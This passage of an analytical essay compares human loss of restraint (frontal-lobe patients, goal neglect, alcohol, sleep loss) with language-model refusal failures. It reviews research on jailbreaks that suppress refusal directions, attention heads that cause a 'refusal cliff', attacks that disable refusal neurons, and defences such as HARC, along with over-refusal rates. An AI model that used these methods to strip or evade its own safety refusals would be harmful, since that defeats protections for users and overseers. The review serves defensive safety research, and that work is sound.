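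She also tended to echo whatever people said to her, so repeating an instruction is weak evidence that she understood it. But in this answer she swapped "I" and "you", which she would not have done if she were only echoing. She could also name the symbols in a row of up to twelve and pick out the one the examiners had told her to look for.

Her single tap copied the examiner's, so she may have failed to inhibit imitation. Other failures are harder to explain that way. When she was asked to tap once on seeing a cross, there was no tap to copy, and she could state the instruction but did nothing. She learned to answer "left" to "one" and "right" to "two", and did so eight times without a mistake. When she also had to raise the matching hand, she sometimes said "right" and raised her left hand, or said the word and did not move.

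Luria and colleagues conclude that the instructions their patient remembered no longer regulated her actions, which is a broader problem than a loss of inhibition. *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* describes a similar gap between knowing and doing in depression, where a patient can list the steps that would help but lies immobile. Someone who knows what to do and doesn't do it is therefore not necessarily disinhibited.

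As with Munakata's three-year-olds, the patient's memory of the instruction may have been too weak to compete with the examiner's tap. A weak memory explains less well why she ignored the cross. Her brain was badly swollen throughout the left hemisphere, so we can't link the problem to one region from her case alone, though Luria and colleagues checked their results on other patients who had lost the front of both frontal lobes.

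Knowing a rule is also different from noticing that one has broken it. When this patient was supposed to make a fist in response to the examiner's raised finger, she raised her own finger and called that correct. She seemed to compare her hand with the examiner's instead of with the instruction. In *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley describe another patient who apparently did notice. He was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet, but he cut the string anyway, saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

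### Goal neglect in healthy people

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996), Duncan, Emslie and colleagues called it goal neglect when someone disregards a requirement they have understood. Duncan and Baddeley also found it in people with no brain injury, using a task with three requirements.

Thirteen pairs of letters or digits appear in the middle of a screen, one pair every 400 ms. A message at the start of the trial specifies which side participants should watch, left or right. They read out the letters on that side and ignore the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears for 200 ms. A plus means they should watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus means the left, so on half the trials they have to switch.

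Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. Everyone had to state the rule correctly before beginning and could still state it afterwards. Two pieces of paper on the table also showed which side went with which sign. Five of seven patients with head injuries mainly affecting the frontal lobes failed.

After the researchers asked the 15 adults about the rule, seven began to follow it and kept doing so. In a second experiment, with 41 people in their sixties, everyone eventually succeeded once the researchers pointed out each mistake. These participants had remembered the rule but followed it only after someone drew their attention to it.

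The rule survives here, but not alongside intact reasoning. People who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair test almost always neglected the sign, and nobody who scored more than one above average did, though few people were at either extreme. Frontal patients, who often neglect rules, also tend to lose fluid intelligence.

The number of instructions matters too. In a third experiment, participants also had to press a key whenever a dot appeared. In the first block of trials, they missed an average of 3.2 dots when the researchers explained the dot task before the letter task, and 6.6 when they explained it last. The dots were just as easy to see either way, so the difference probably comes from how well people had prepared to act on the instruction.

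Knowledge of the rule does not always survive. In a 2012 study of rule-following, Duncan and colleagues taught 88 people two tasks with five rules each and counted a rule as neglected if someone got fewer than a quarter of its trials right. People neglected 28% of the rules, and at the end they could still correctly describe 65% of the ones they had neglected.

### Objects within reach, and patient EVR

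In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects he put in their hands, which he called utilisation behaviour. Healthy people in this situation usually ask what they are supposed to do. *Sense of agency in health and disease* gives the example of a patient who puts on a pair of glasses lying in front of him, then a second pair on top. Much like Jackson, Lhermitte thought that frontal damage had released activity in the parietal lobes, further back in the brain.

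These patients do not seem to recognize that they did anything wrong. According to *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014), they notice no conflict between what they did and what they intended, and say they wanted to do it. But Lhermitte may not have given them a rule to break, since handing someone an object can look like an invitation to use it. Shallice and colleagues therefore placed objects on the desk while the patient was busy with another task.

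Besnard and colleagues later tried several methods of eliciting utilisation behaviour in 60 patients with brain damage. No patient used the objects when the examiner left them nearby. Among the 30 with frontal damage, 3 used objects under Lhermitte's method, and 12 did so when the examiner uncovered objects while the patients were describing everyday activities. Utilisation behaviour can occur in patients with normal scores on inhibition tests such as the Stroop task. Besnard's team suggested that the patients had trouble working out what other people were thinking. If so, some may have misread what the examiner wanted.

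EVR, the accountant whose finances and marriages collapsed after his frontal lobe operation, is a better example of surviving knowledge. In 1991 Saver and Damasio tested his social understanding by asking him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, predict what would happen next and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better, so his trouble evidently didn't come from forgetting how people ought to behave.

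These tests describe a situation and ask a definite question about it, whereas in daily life EVR had to recognise for himself that a decision was needed. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, suggest that clear rules of this kind help such patients do well in a clinic. They also found little research on people who do well on tests but badly in everyday life. Their search found 28 relevant documents, including seven case studies, six of them from before 2000. Later articles mostly cited the same few patients or each other. EVR's case shows that this pattern can occur, but the literature doesn't establish how common it is.

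### Noticing mistakes after a drink

Alcohol may affect people's ability to notice mistakes before it affects how many they make. Scalp electrodes record a negative wave, called the error-related negativity, between 50 and 200 ms after someone presses a wrong key. *Advances in Electrophysiological Research* describes this wave as preconscious and associates a later positive wave, at around 300 ms, with awareness of the error.

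In 2002 Ridderinkhof and colleagues gave people low doses of alcohol before a task with conflicting information. According to *Errors and Action Monitoring*, the drinkers made no more errors than people given a placebo and responded only about 8 ms later, but their error-related negativity, a brain signal that follows mistakes, was smaller. Conflicting information usually interferes less just after a mistake, probably because people become more careful, but this improvement disappeared in the drinkers. Their brains responded normally to the displays themselves, so poor perception probably doesn't explain these changes.

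One explanation starts from a theory, described in *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments*, that an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes detects conflict between responses and signals the need for more control. If alcohol weakens this signal, drinkers who know the rules may do less to adjust their behavior after breaking one. They may still be aware of their mistakes, because awareness is associated with the later wave.

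### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can look for recognition of harm directly in a language model's activations. The chat format puts a few marker tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the end of the request with those at the last marker. They chose these positions because models refused much less often when the markers were left out.

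At the end of the request, activations grouped by harm. Harmful requests that the model would go on to answer resembled harmful requests that it would refuse. At the last marker, activations grouped by outcome, so the same answered requests now resembled harmless ones. The researchers defined a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

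In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

Strengthening either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Their slides give these examples:

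| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer for harmless requests at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that the model's judgement had not changed. The second row needs some caution, because if the refusal direction makes the model answer "No" to any request, the answer no longer shows how the model judged harm. The test is stronger evidence that the two directions have different effects than it is that refusal leaves the judgement unchanged.

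A finding by Zhao and colleagues more directly supports the claim that a model still recognizes harm when it fails to refuse. After they trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal signal of harm barely changed. Some jailbreaks also reduced the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. Used as a detector in a Qwen2 model, the harm signal correctly classified 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

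A detector that misses a quarter of cases also suggests that recognition sometimes fails. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that ties recognition of harm to refusal, found that some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness direction before the model writes a word, while others suppress the refusal direction. *HARC* also reports that recognition can come later, with models registering harmful content as they write it even after missing the harm in the request. In that case the model is more like someone who realises halfway through a remark that it is offensive than someone who knows better from the start.

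### The refusal cliff

The written thinking of reasoning models lets researchers follow these signals over a longer stretch of text. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates one property from a model's activations. Theirs estimated the probability of refusal at each token:

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

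Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights the probe learns, and *b* is a constant. The probe calculates *w*·*h* the same way as the strength of the refusal direction. The estimated probability is 88% if *w*·*h* + *b* is 2 and 12% if it is −2. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples of refusals and normal replies, and it classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

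In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose during the thinking, then levelled off about as high as in safer models. It fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed piece of text that closes the thinking. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff.

They traced it to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They gave the probe each head's output separately and found that a small number of heads lowered the score. When they disabled the 3% of heads that lowered it most, harmful answers fell to less than 10%. They did not disable more than that when generating replies, because removing many heads can make a model's text incoherent.

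This is active suppression of refusal. If these models had complied because a restraining mechanism was damaged, disabling more of the network should not have restored their refusals. These heads seem to favour answering over refusing, so competition between responses describes the failure better than loss of restraint.

The models' reasoning also contributed to the failure of restraint. When Yin and colleagues cut it short and made the models answer immediately, the fall was smaller and the models refused more often. In the popular picture of drunkenness, by contrast, reasoning survives but does not contribute to the loss of restraint.

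Some reasoning models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff, and their refusal scores sometimes rose at the end. The cliff therefore probably results from how developers trained particular models, not from a general weakness of refusal.

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose examples for further safety training. They scored each example by how far the refusal signal fell:

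misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end

The 700 examples with the largest falls were about 1.7% of the 40,000 available. These are the percentages for two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output:

| Training | Harmful answers, 8B model | Harmful answers, 7B model | Exam score, 8B model | Exam score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
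| 700 examples | 5.0 | 3.0 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| All examples | 2.5 | 1.0 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

Yin and colleagues reason that so little training was enough to restore refusals because the models could already recognise harm. That is plausible, but Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2's refusals by updating its weights only six times. If a little training can change refusal in either direction, restoring it quickly is only modest evidence that the model already tended to refuse.

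### A map of refusal failures

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that when Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, complied with harmful requests, it had represented the harm but had not controlled its response. Borrowing the idea of a brain map, they sorted the model's internal features into 270 groups and labelled each group by what seemed to activate it. Groups with labels such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" were more active when the model refused harmful requests. When it complied, activity shifted towards groups related to plans and concrete actions.

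The labels make this sound more like a human lapse than the evidence supports. Refusals often mention law and morality, while harmful answers contain instructions, so some of the difference may reflect the content of the text rather than the reason the model produced it. Gemma2-2B also appears to be the pretrained version, in which case its failures were not a loss of trained restraint.

Changing the activity of these groups raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma2-2B refused from 38.3% to 98.6%, which is stronger evidence that the groups matter. But the share would have risen just as much if the model had started refusing everything. Sun and colleagues say their comparison with the brain does not imply biological equivalence.

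### What it means to "know" the rule

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an inclination to refuse. The high score during the model's thinking could then mean only that the model was still discussing something dangerous.

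Probes can also respond to surface wording. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post, warns that a direction can seem accurate on examples like those used to find it while relying on vocabulary or sentence structure. It also found that different kinds of harm did not share a single direction. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* compares requests such as how to make a bomb and how to make a candle. It argues that an apparent harmfulness direction may come from confusing the manner of a request with its content.

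Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more convincing than a probe alone because changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about harm, so the model uses this information for at least one purpose. But after training to comply, the same signal no longer prevented a harmful answer. A model can use information to answer a question even when that information has little influence on what else it does, much as Luria's patient could repeat her instructions but not act on them.

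People's accounts of what they know are also imperfect evidence. *Sense of agency in health and disease* reports that patients with utilisation behaviour give superficial explanations when challenged, so they may be making up a reason afterwards. In Duncan and Baddeley's experiment, asking about the neglected rule helped some people start following it. Someone who states the rule correctly may therefore not have been thinking of it while breaking it, because the question may have reminded them. Zhao and colleagues' added question could have a similar effect, since it directs the model to consider harm.

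Recognising harm is also different from knowing a rule against helping. Luria's patient could state what she was supposed to do, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm. A model trained to comply might recognise the harm but no longer tend to treat it as a reason to refuse. A model that says it should refuse a request and then carries it out would be a closer match to goal neglect.

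## Do the same remedies restore restraint in people and networks?

If people and networks lose restraint through the same mechanism, a treatment that works in one should have a counterpart that works in the other. Remedies also help show what went wrong. For example, if a small reward restores a drinker's ability to stop an action, alcohol can't have destroyed the mechanism for stopping.

### Reward and caffeine after drinking

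In *An alcohol model of impaired inhibitory control and its treatment in humans* (1999), Fillmore and Vogel-Sprott tested whether rewards and caffeine could restore restraint after drinking. Thirty-five male social drinkers practised a task with go and stop signals, then repeated it after being split into five groups of seven. One group drank a placebo and another drank 0.62 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. The other three drank the same amount of alcohol but also received rewards, caffeine or both. Alcohol alone impaired stopping, and all three treatments counteracted the impairment.

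With seven men in each group, a difference must be at least about 1.6 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the treatments may have reduced the impairment without removing it. Reward may also have helped by making the drinkers wait before responding, as threats of electric shock may have done in Nieuwenhuys and colleagues' sleep experiment.

Reward also helps with tasks that don't involve stopping a movement. Grattan and Vogel-Sprott (2001), in *Maintaining intentional control of behavior under alcohol*, had 32 men study a list of words and later complete the beginnings of words. The method they used, process dissociation, separates intentional from automatic use of memory:

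control = use of studied words when trying to use them − use when trying to avoid them

The control score is the rate at which someone uses studied words when trying to, minus the rate when trying not to, so rates of 60% and 20% give a score of 0.4. Alcohol lowered control in men who received no reward. Among men who earned money and praise for correct answers, those given alcohol did not differ significantly from those given a placebo. Reward made no difference to sober men, and neither alcohol nor reward changed the automatic use of memory.

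This fits the general-weakening view, because reward seems to strengthen control over memory as well as movement. It counts less against the separate-mechanism view than it may seem, because avoiding a studied word arguably requires inhibition too.

The kind of incentive matters. In *Alcohol effects on behavioral control*, the experimenters varied the likelihood and size of punishment. Alcohol interfered most with responses to the signals when reward and punishment were about equally likely, but the size of the punishment did not change its effect. Rewards can also undermine restraint. *Inhibitory control is affected by reward in patients with alcohol use disorder* reports that patients performed about as well as healthy people when no reward was at stake but worse when one was.

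The caffeine result did not hold up in a later experiment. In *Dissociative antagonistic effects of caffeine on alcohol-induced impairment of behavioral control* (2003), 12 drinkers did a cued go/no-go task after different combinations of alcohol and caffeine. Alcohol impaired both responding and withholding, but caffeine improved only responding. Caffeine may act on only one of two separate processes, or it could have sped up both without reducing the number of failures, because on the race model faster responses are harder to stop.

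### Recovery sleep

In *Recovery Sleep Reverses Impaired Response Inhibition due to Sleep Restriction*, Jin, Ye and colleagues (2015) kept 14 men awake for 36 hours and then let them sleep for eight. The men took a go/no-go test every 12 hours while awake and again after sleeping. Arrows appeared for 80 ms, and the men had to press for one direction but not for the other, which made up a third of the arrows. Technical errors left usable data from 12 men.

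| Time of test | Correct responses to go signals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 92.4% | 13.4% |
| 12 hours awake | 91.9% | 12.8% |
| 24 hours awake | 81.7% | 14.4% |
| 36 hours awake | 84.5% | 13.3% |

False alarms hardly changed, so by the usual measure there was no impaired inhibition for sleep to reverse. The response rate to go signals did recover, rising to about 90% after the night's sleep. In Drummond's early results, by contrast, people gave more false alarms but still responded to most go signals.

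Jin and colleagues based their conclusion about inhibition mainly on brain waves. One wave that follows no-go signals shrank after 36 hours awake. It grew after sleep, but not significantly. They cite researchers who disagree about whether one night is enough for a full recovery. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sleep restores attention than that it restores inhibition.

Recovery can take much longer after years of heavy drinking. *Recovery of neuropsychological function following abstinence from alcohol*, a review of studies that followed people with alcohol use disorder, found that response inhibition was generally poor at first. It improved in most of the studies, and in some it recovered fully after 6 to 12 months without alcohol.

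### Goal management training

Rest can't replace brain tissue that an injury has destroyed, so rehabilitation often teaches patients to work around the loss. One such programme is goal management training, which Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues (2013) describe in *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* as learning a procedure for dividing daily tasks into steps.

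Patients also learn to interrupt what they are doing and compare it with their goal. *Cognitive Rehabilitation for Neurocognitive Late Effects in Adult Survivors* describes a version that taught people who had leukaemia as children to "stop the autopilot". Between sessions, they received "STOP!" text messages at random times of day.

*Rehabilitation of executive functioning in patients with frontal lobe brain damage* reports that the training improved scores on the Sustained Attention to Response Task, the test Robertson and colleagues had used with brain-injured patients, and on a problem-solving test unlike anything in the training. The patients' own ratings of their everyday difficulties did not change significantly.

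The evidence for Goal Management Training has grown stronger over time, but the benefits are modest. *Goal Management Training for Rehabilitation of Executive Functions* (Krasny-Pacini and Chevignard, 2014) reviewed 12 studies of people with brain injuries and found insufficient evidence to support the training. *Effectiveness of Goal Management Training® in Improving Executive Functions* (Stamenova and Levine, 2019) combined 21 studies of adults, not all of whom had brain injuries. Executive functioning improved by 0.23 standard deviations, everyday activities by 0.39 and working memory by 0.44.

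If the training repaired a damaged stopping mechanism, inhibition should improve more than other abilities, but these results show no sign of that. The training seems instead to help people keep a goal in mind, which would also explain why some of Duncan and Baddeley's participants began to follow a neglected rule once someone asked them about it. In patients who benefit, the stopping mechanism may still be damaged, and they may have learned to rely on it less.

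### Spreading refusal across more neurons

Researchers who try to make refusal more robust in networks usually intervene before it fails. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a method called distributed safety alignment, which is meant to keep models refusing even after an attacker has disabled the neurons that refusal depends on most.

They first estimated how much each neuron contributes to refusal. The estimate uses the refusal loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to a suitable refusal:

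score = average of max(0, −activity × slope)

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the neuron becomes more active. If a neuron has an activity of 2 and a slope of −0.1, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.2, so the neuron supports refusal. If the slope is +0.1, switching it off should lower the loss, and the neuron scores zero.

Xie and colleagues then switched off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons and retrained the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They also switched off a random 15% of the remaining neurons' activity at each step, so that refusal would not depend on another small group. After training, they switched all the neurons back on.

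The table gives the number of harmful replies to 313 requests, before and after this training. The second row gives the counts when an attacker disables the neurons that matter most for refusal.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 14 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| Refusal neurons disabled | 279 → 9 | 176 → 7 |
| Refusal direction removed | 299 → 289 | 133 → 17 |

Most of the improvement came from the retraining itself. When Xie and colleagues retrained the Qwen model in the ordinary way, without switching neurons off, the attack on refusal neurons produced no more than 38 harmful replies. Switching neurons off during training therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the fall from 279 to 9.

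The last row also shows a limit to the redundancy. Even when many neurons contribute to refusal, they can all feed into the same direction, which would explain why removing that direction defeated the Qwen model's refusals. The Llama model was much less affected, so not every model has this weakness.

The Qwen model solved 80.7% of mathematical word problems after training, up from 73.6%, probably because the harmless training examples included reasoning problems. Xie and colleagues checked for needless refusals only by counting how many harmless questions the models answered. After training, the Qwen model answered all of them and the Llama model answered 92.5%, but there is no figure for either model before training. They also did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model is most likely to refuse.

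### Tying recognition of harm to refusal

*HARC* aims at the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Its method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, uses separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the request and for the first 32 tokens of the reply. For each request, it measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the request is harmful, training tries to reduce this penalty:

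penalty = max(0, *m* − harm signal) + max(0, *m* − refusal signal)

Here *m* is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose *m* is 0.5, the harm signal is 0.6 and the refusal signal is 0.1. The harm signal is above *m*, so it adds nothing to the penalty, while the refusal signal adds 0.4. Training therefore strengthens refusal where the model has recognised harm but is not about to refuse. For harmless requests, training pushes both signals down to zero or below. It also applies these penalties during the reply, to catch harm that the model misses in the request.

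Two further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Training raises both signals whenever a request is harmful, but nothing in the penalty makes one cause the other, so "coupling" slightly overstates the link.

The results in the table are percentages. The first results column averages four kinds of jailbreak, and the second covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Plain retraining used the same examples as HARC but not its penalties on the two signals. RepBend is an earlier method that also changes a model's internal activity.

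| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Needless refusals | Word problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain retraining | 15.7 | 23.9 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain retraining | 25.7 | 33.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RepBend | 1.9 | 100.0 | 79.6 |
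| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 80.4 |

RepBend protected best against jailbreaks, but its Qwen model refused every harmless request in the test. Plain retraining again gave most of the protection. Beyond that, HARC mainly made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as they refused fewer harmless requests than the originals did. On a second test of needless refusals, though, its Llama model got slightly worse, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

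HARC worked poorly against requests disguised as computer code, which still succeeded 29% of the time with Llama, compared with 35% before. The model barely recognizes such requests as harmful, so training has little recognition to strengthen. Further training on only about 160 harmful examples also removes the protection. *HARC* attributes this to how little of the network the method changes, which is also why it preserves the model's abilities.

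### Training on safe reasoning

In reasoning models, developers can also train what the model writes before it answers. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 50,000 harmful and harmless requests to a large reasoning model and collected five responses to each. They kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples of reasoning followed by an answer, which they used to train two smaller models.

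For comparison, they trained the same models on safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contained no such reasoning. They also tested the original models with an empty space where the reasoning should be, so that the models had to answer at once. These are the percentages of safe responses to harmful requests and of coding problems solved:

| Version | Safe, 7B model | Safe, 8B model | Coding, 7B model | Coding, 8B model |
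|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Trained on safe reasoning | 53.4 | 62.3 | 39.6 | 40.5 |
| Trained on answers without reasoning | 95.2 | 98.1 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Original, reasoning skipped | 99.7 | 99.7 | not reported | not reported |

Training on safe reasoning preserved coding ability but left many unsafe responses. Skipping the reasoning made the models far safer. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, because Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together. In one of their tests, 22% of responses had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. But the result also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that cutting models' reasoning short made them refuse more often.

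Jiang and colleagues did not report how often their models refused harmless requests, so some of the safest versions may have refused too much. Their method also trains a model to imitate reasoning that ended safely, not to consult a rule. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, comes closer to consulting rules because it teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. SafeChain's modest results are therefore weak evidence of how well explicit rules would work.

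### Which remedies correspond

Deliberative alignment is the nearest counterpart to goal management training, since both are designed to bring a known rule to mind before the model or patient acts. The resemblance is limited because a patient pauses to interrupt a habit, whereas a model's written reasoning can itself lead it towards a harmful answer. HARC also partly resembles the training. It is designed to make recognition affect behaviour even after a reply has begun, much as patients learn to check what they are doing partway through a task.

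Redundancy has a looser parallel in patients who learn a new strategy, which gives them another way to reach a goal. Xie and colleagues' models similarly gain other neurons that can produce a refusal, but unlike the patients, they learn before the damage. A closer human experiment would have healthy people practise stopping while magnetic stimulation disrupted the right inferior frontal cortex. It would then test whether they stopped better under later disruption than people who had practised without stimulation.

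Reward has no obvious counterpart among these methods. Developers use rewards in training, but those change the model's weights, whereas a drinker can respond to the promise of money immediately. Reward may be more like the standing instructions that kept Llama-2 70B refusing after Arditi and colleagues removed its refusal direction. Like the rewarded drinkers, the altered model could still show restraint when given more reason to.

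Rest can restore restraint in people but not in networks, because a network with fixed weights does not tire and altered weights do not heal on their own. Sobering up has a closer parallel, since a model recovers immediately when noise is no longer added to its activations. Developers can also replace a damaged model with a saved copy, which is not possible for a patient.

None of the three network methods came from research on human inhibition. Xie and colleagues were responding to attacks that disable particular neurons, *HARC* built on studies of directions inside models, and Jiang and colleagues wanted safety examples that matched the way reasoning models write. The similarities to human remedies are therefore coincidental. They are also fairly general, since backup systems and reminders help in many settings that involve nothing like inhibition.

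Researchers could still adapt the "STOP!" messages from the human work by inserting brief reminders of a safety rule at random points in a long conversation and comparing them with neutral messages of the same length. If the reminders reduced harmful compliance without increasing needless refusals, the model's problem would look more like goal neglect than an inability to refuse.
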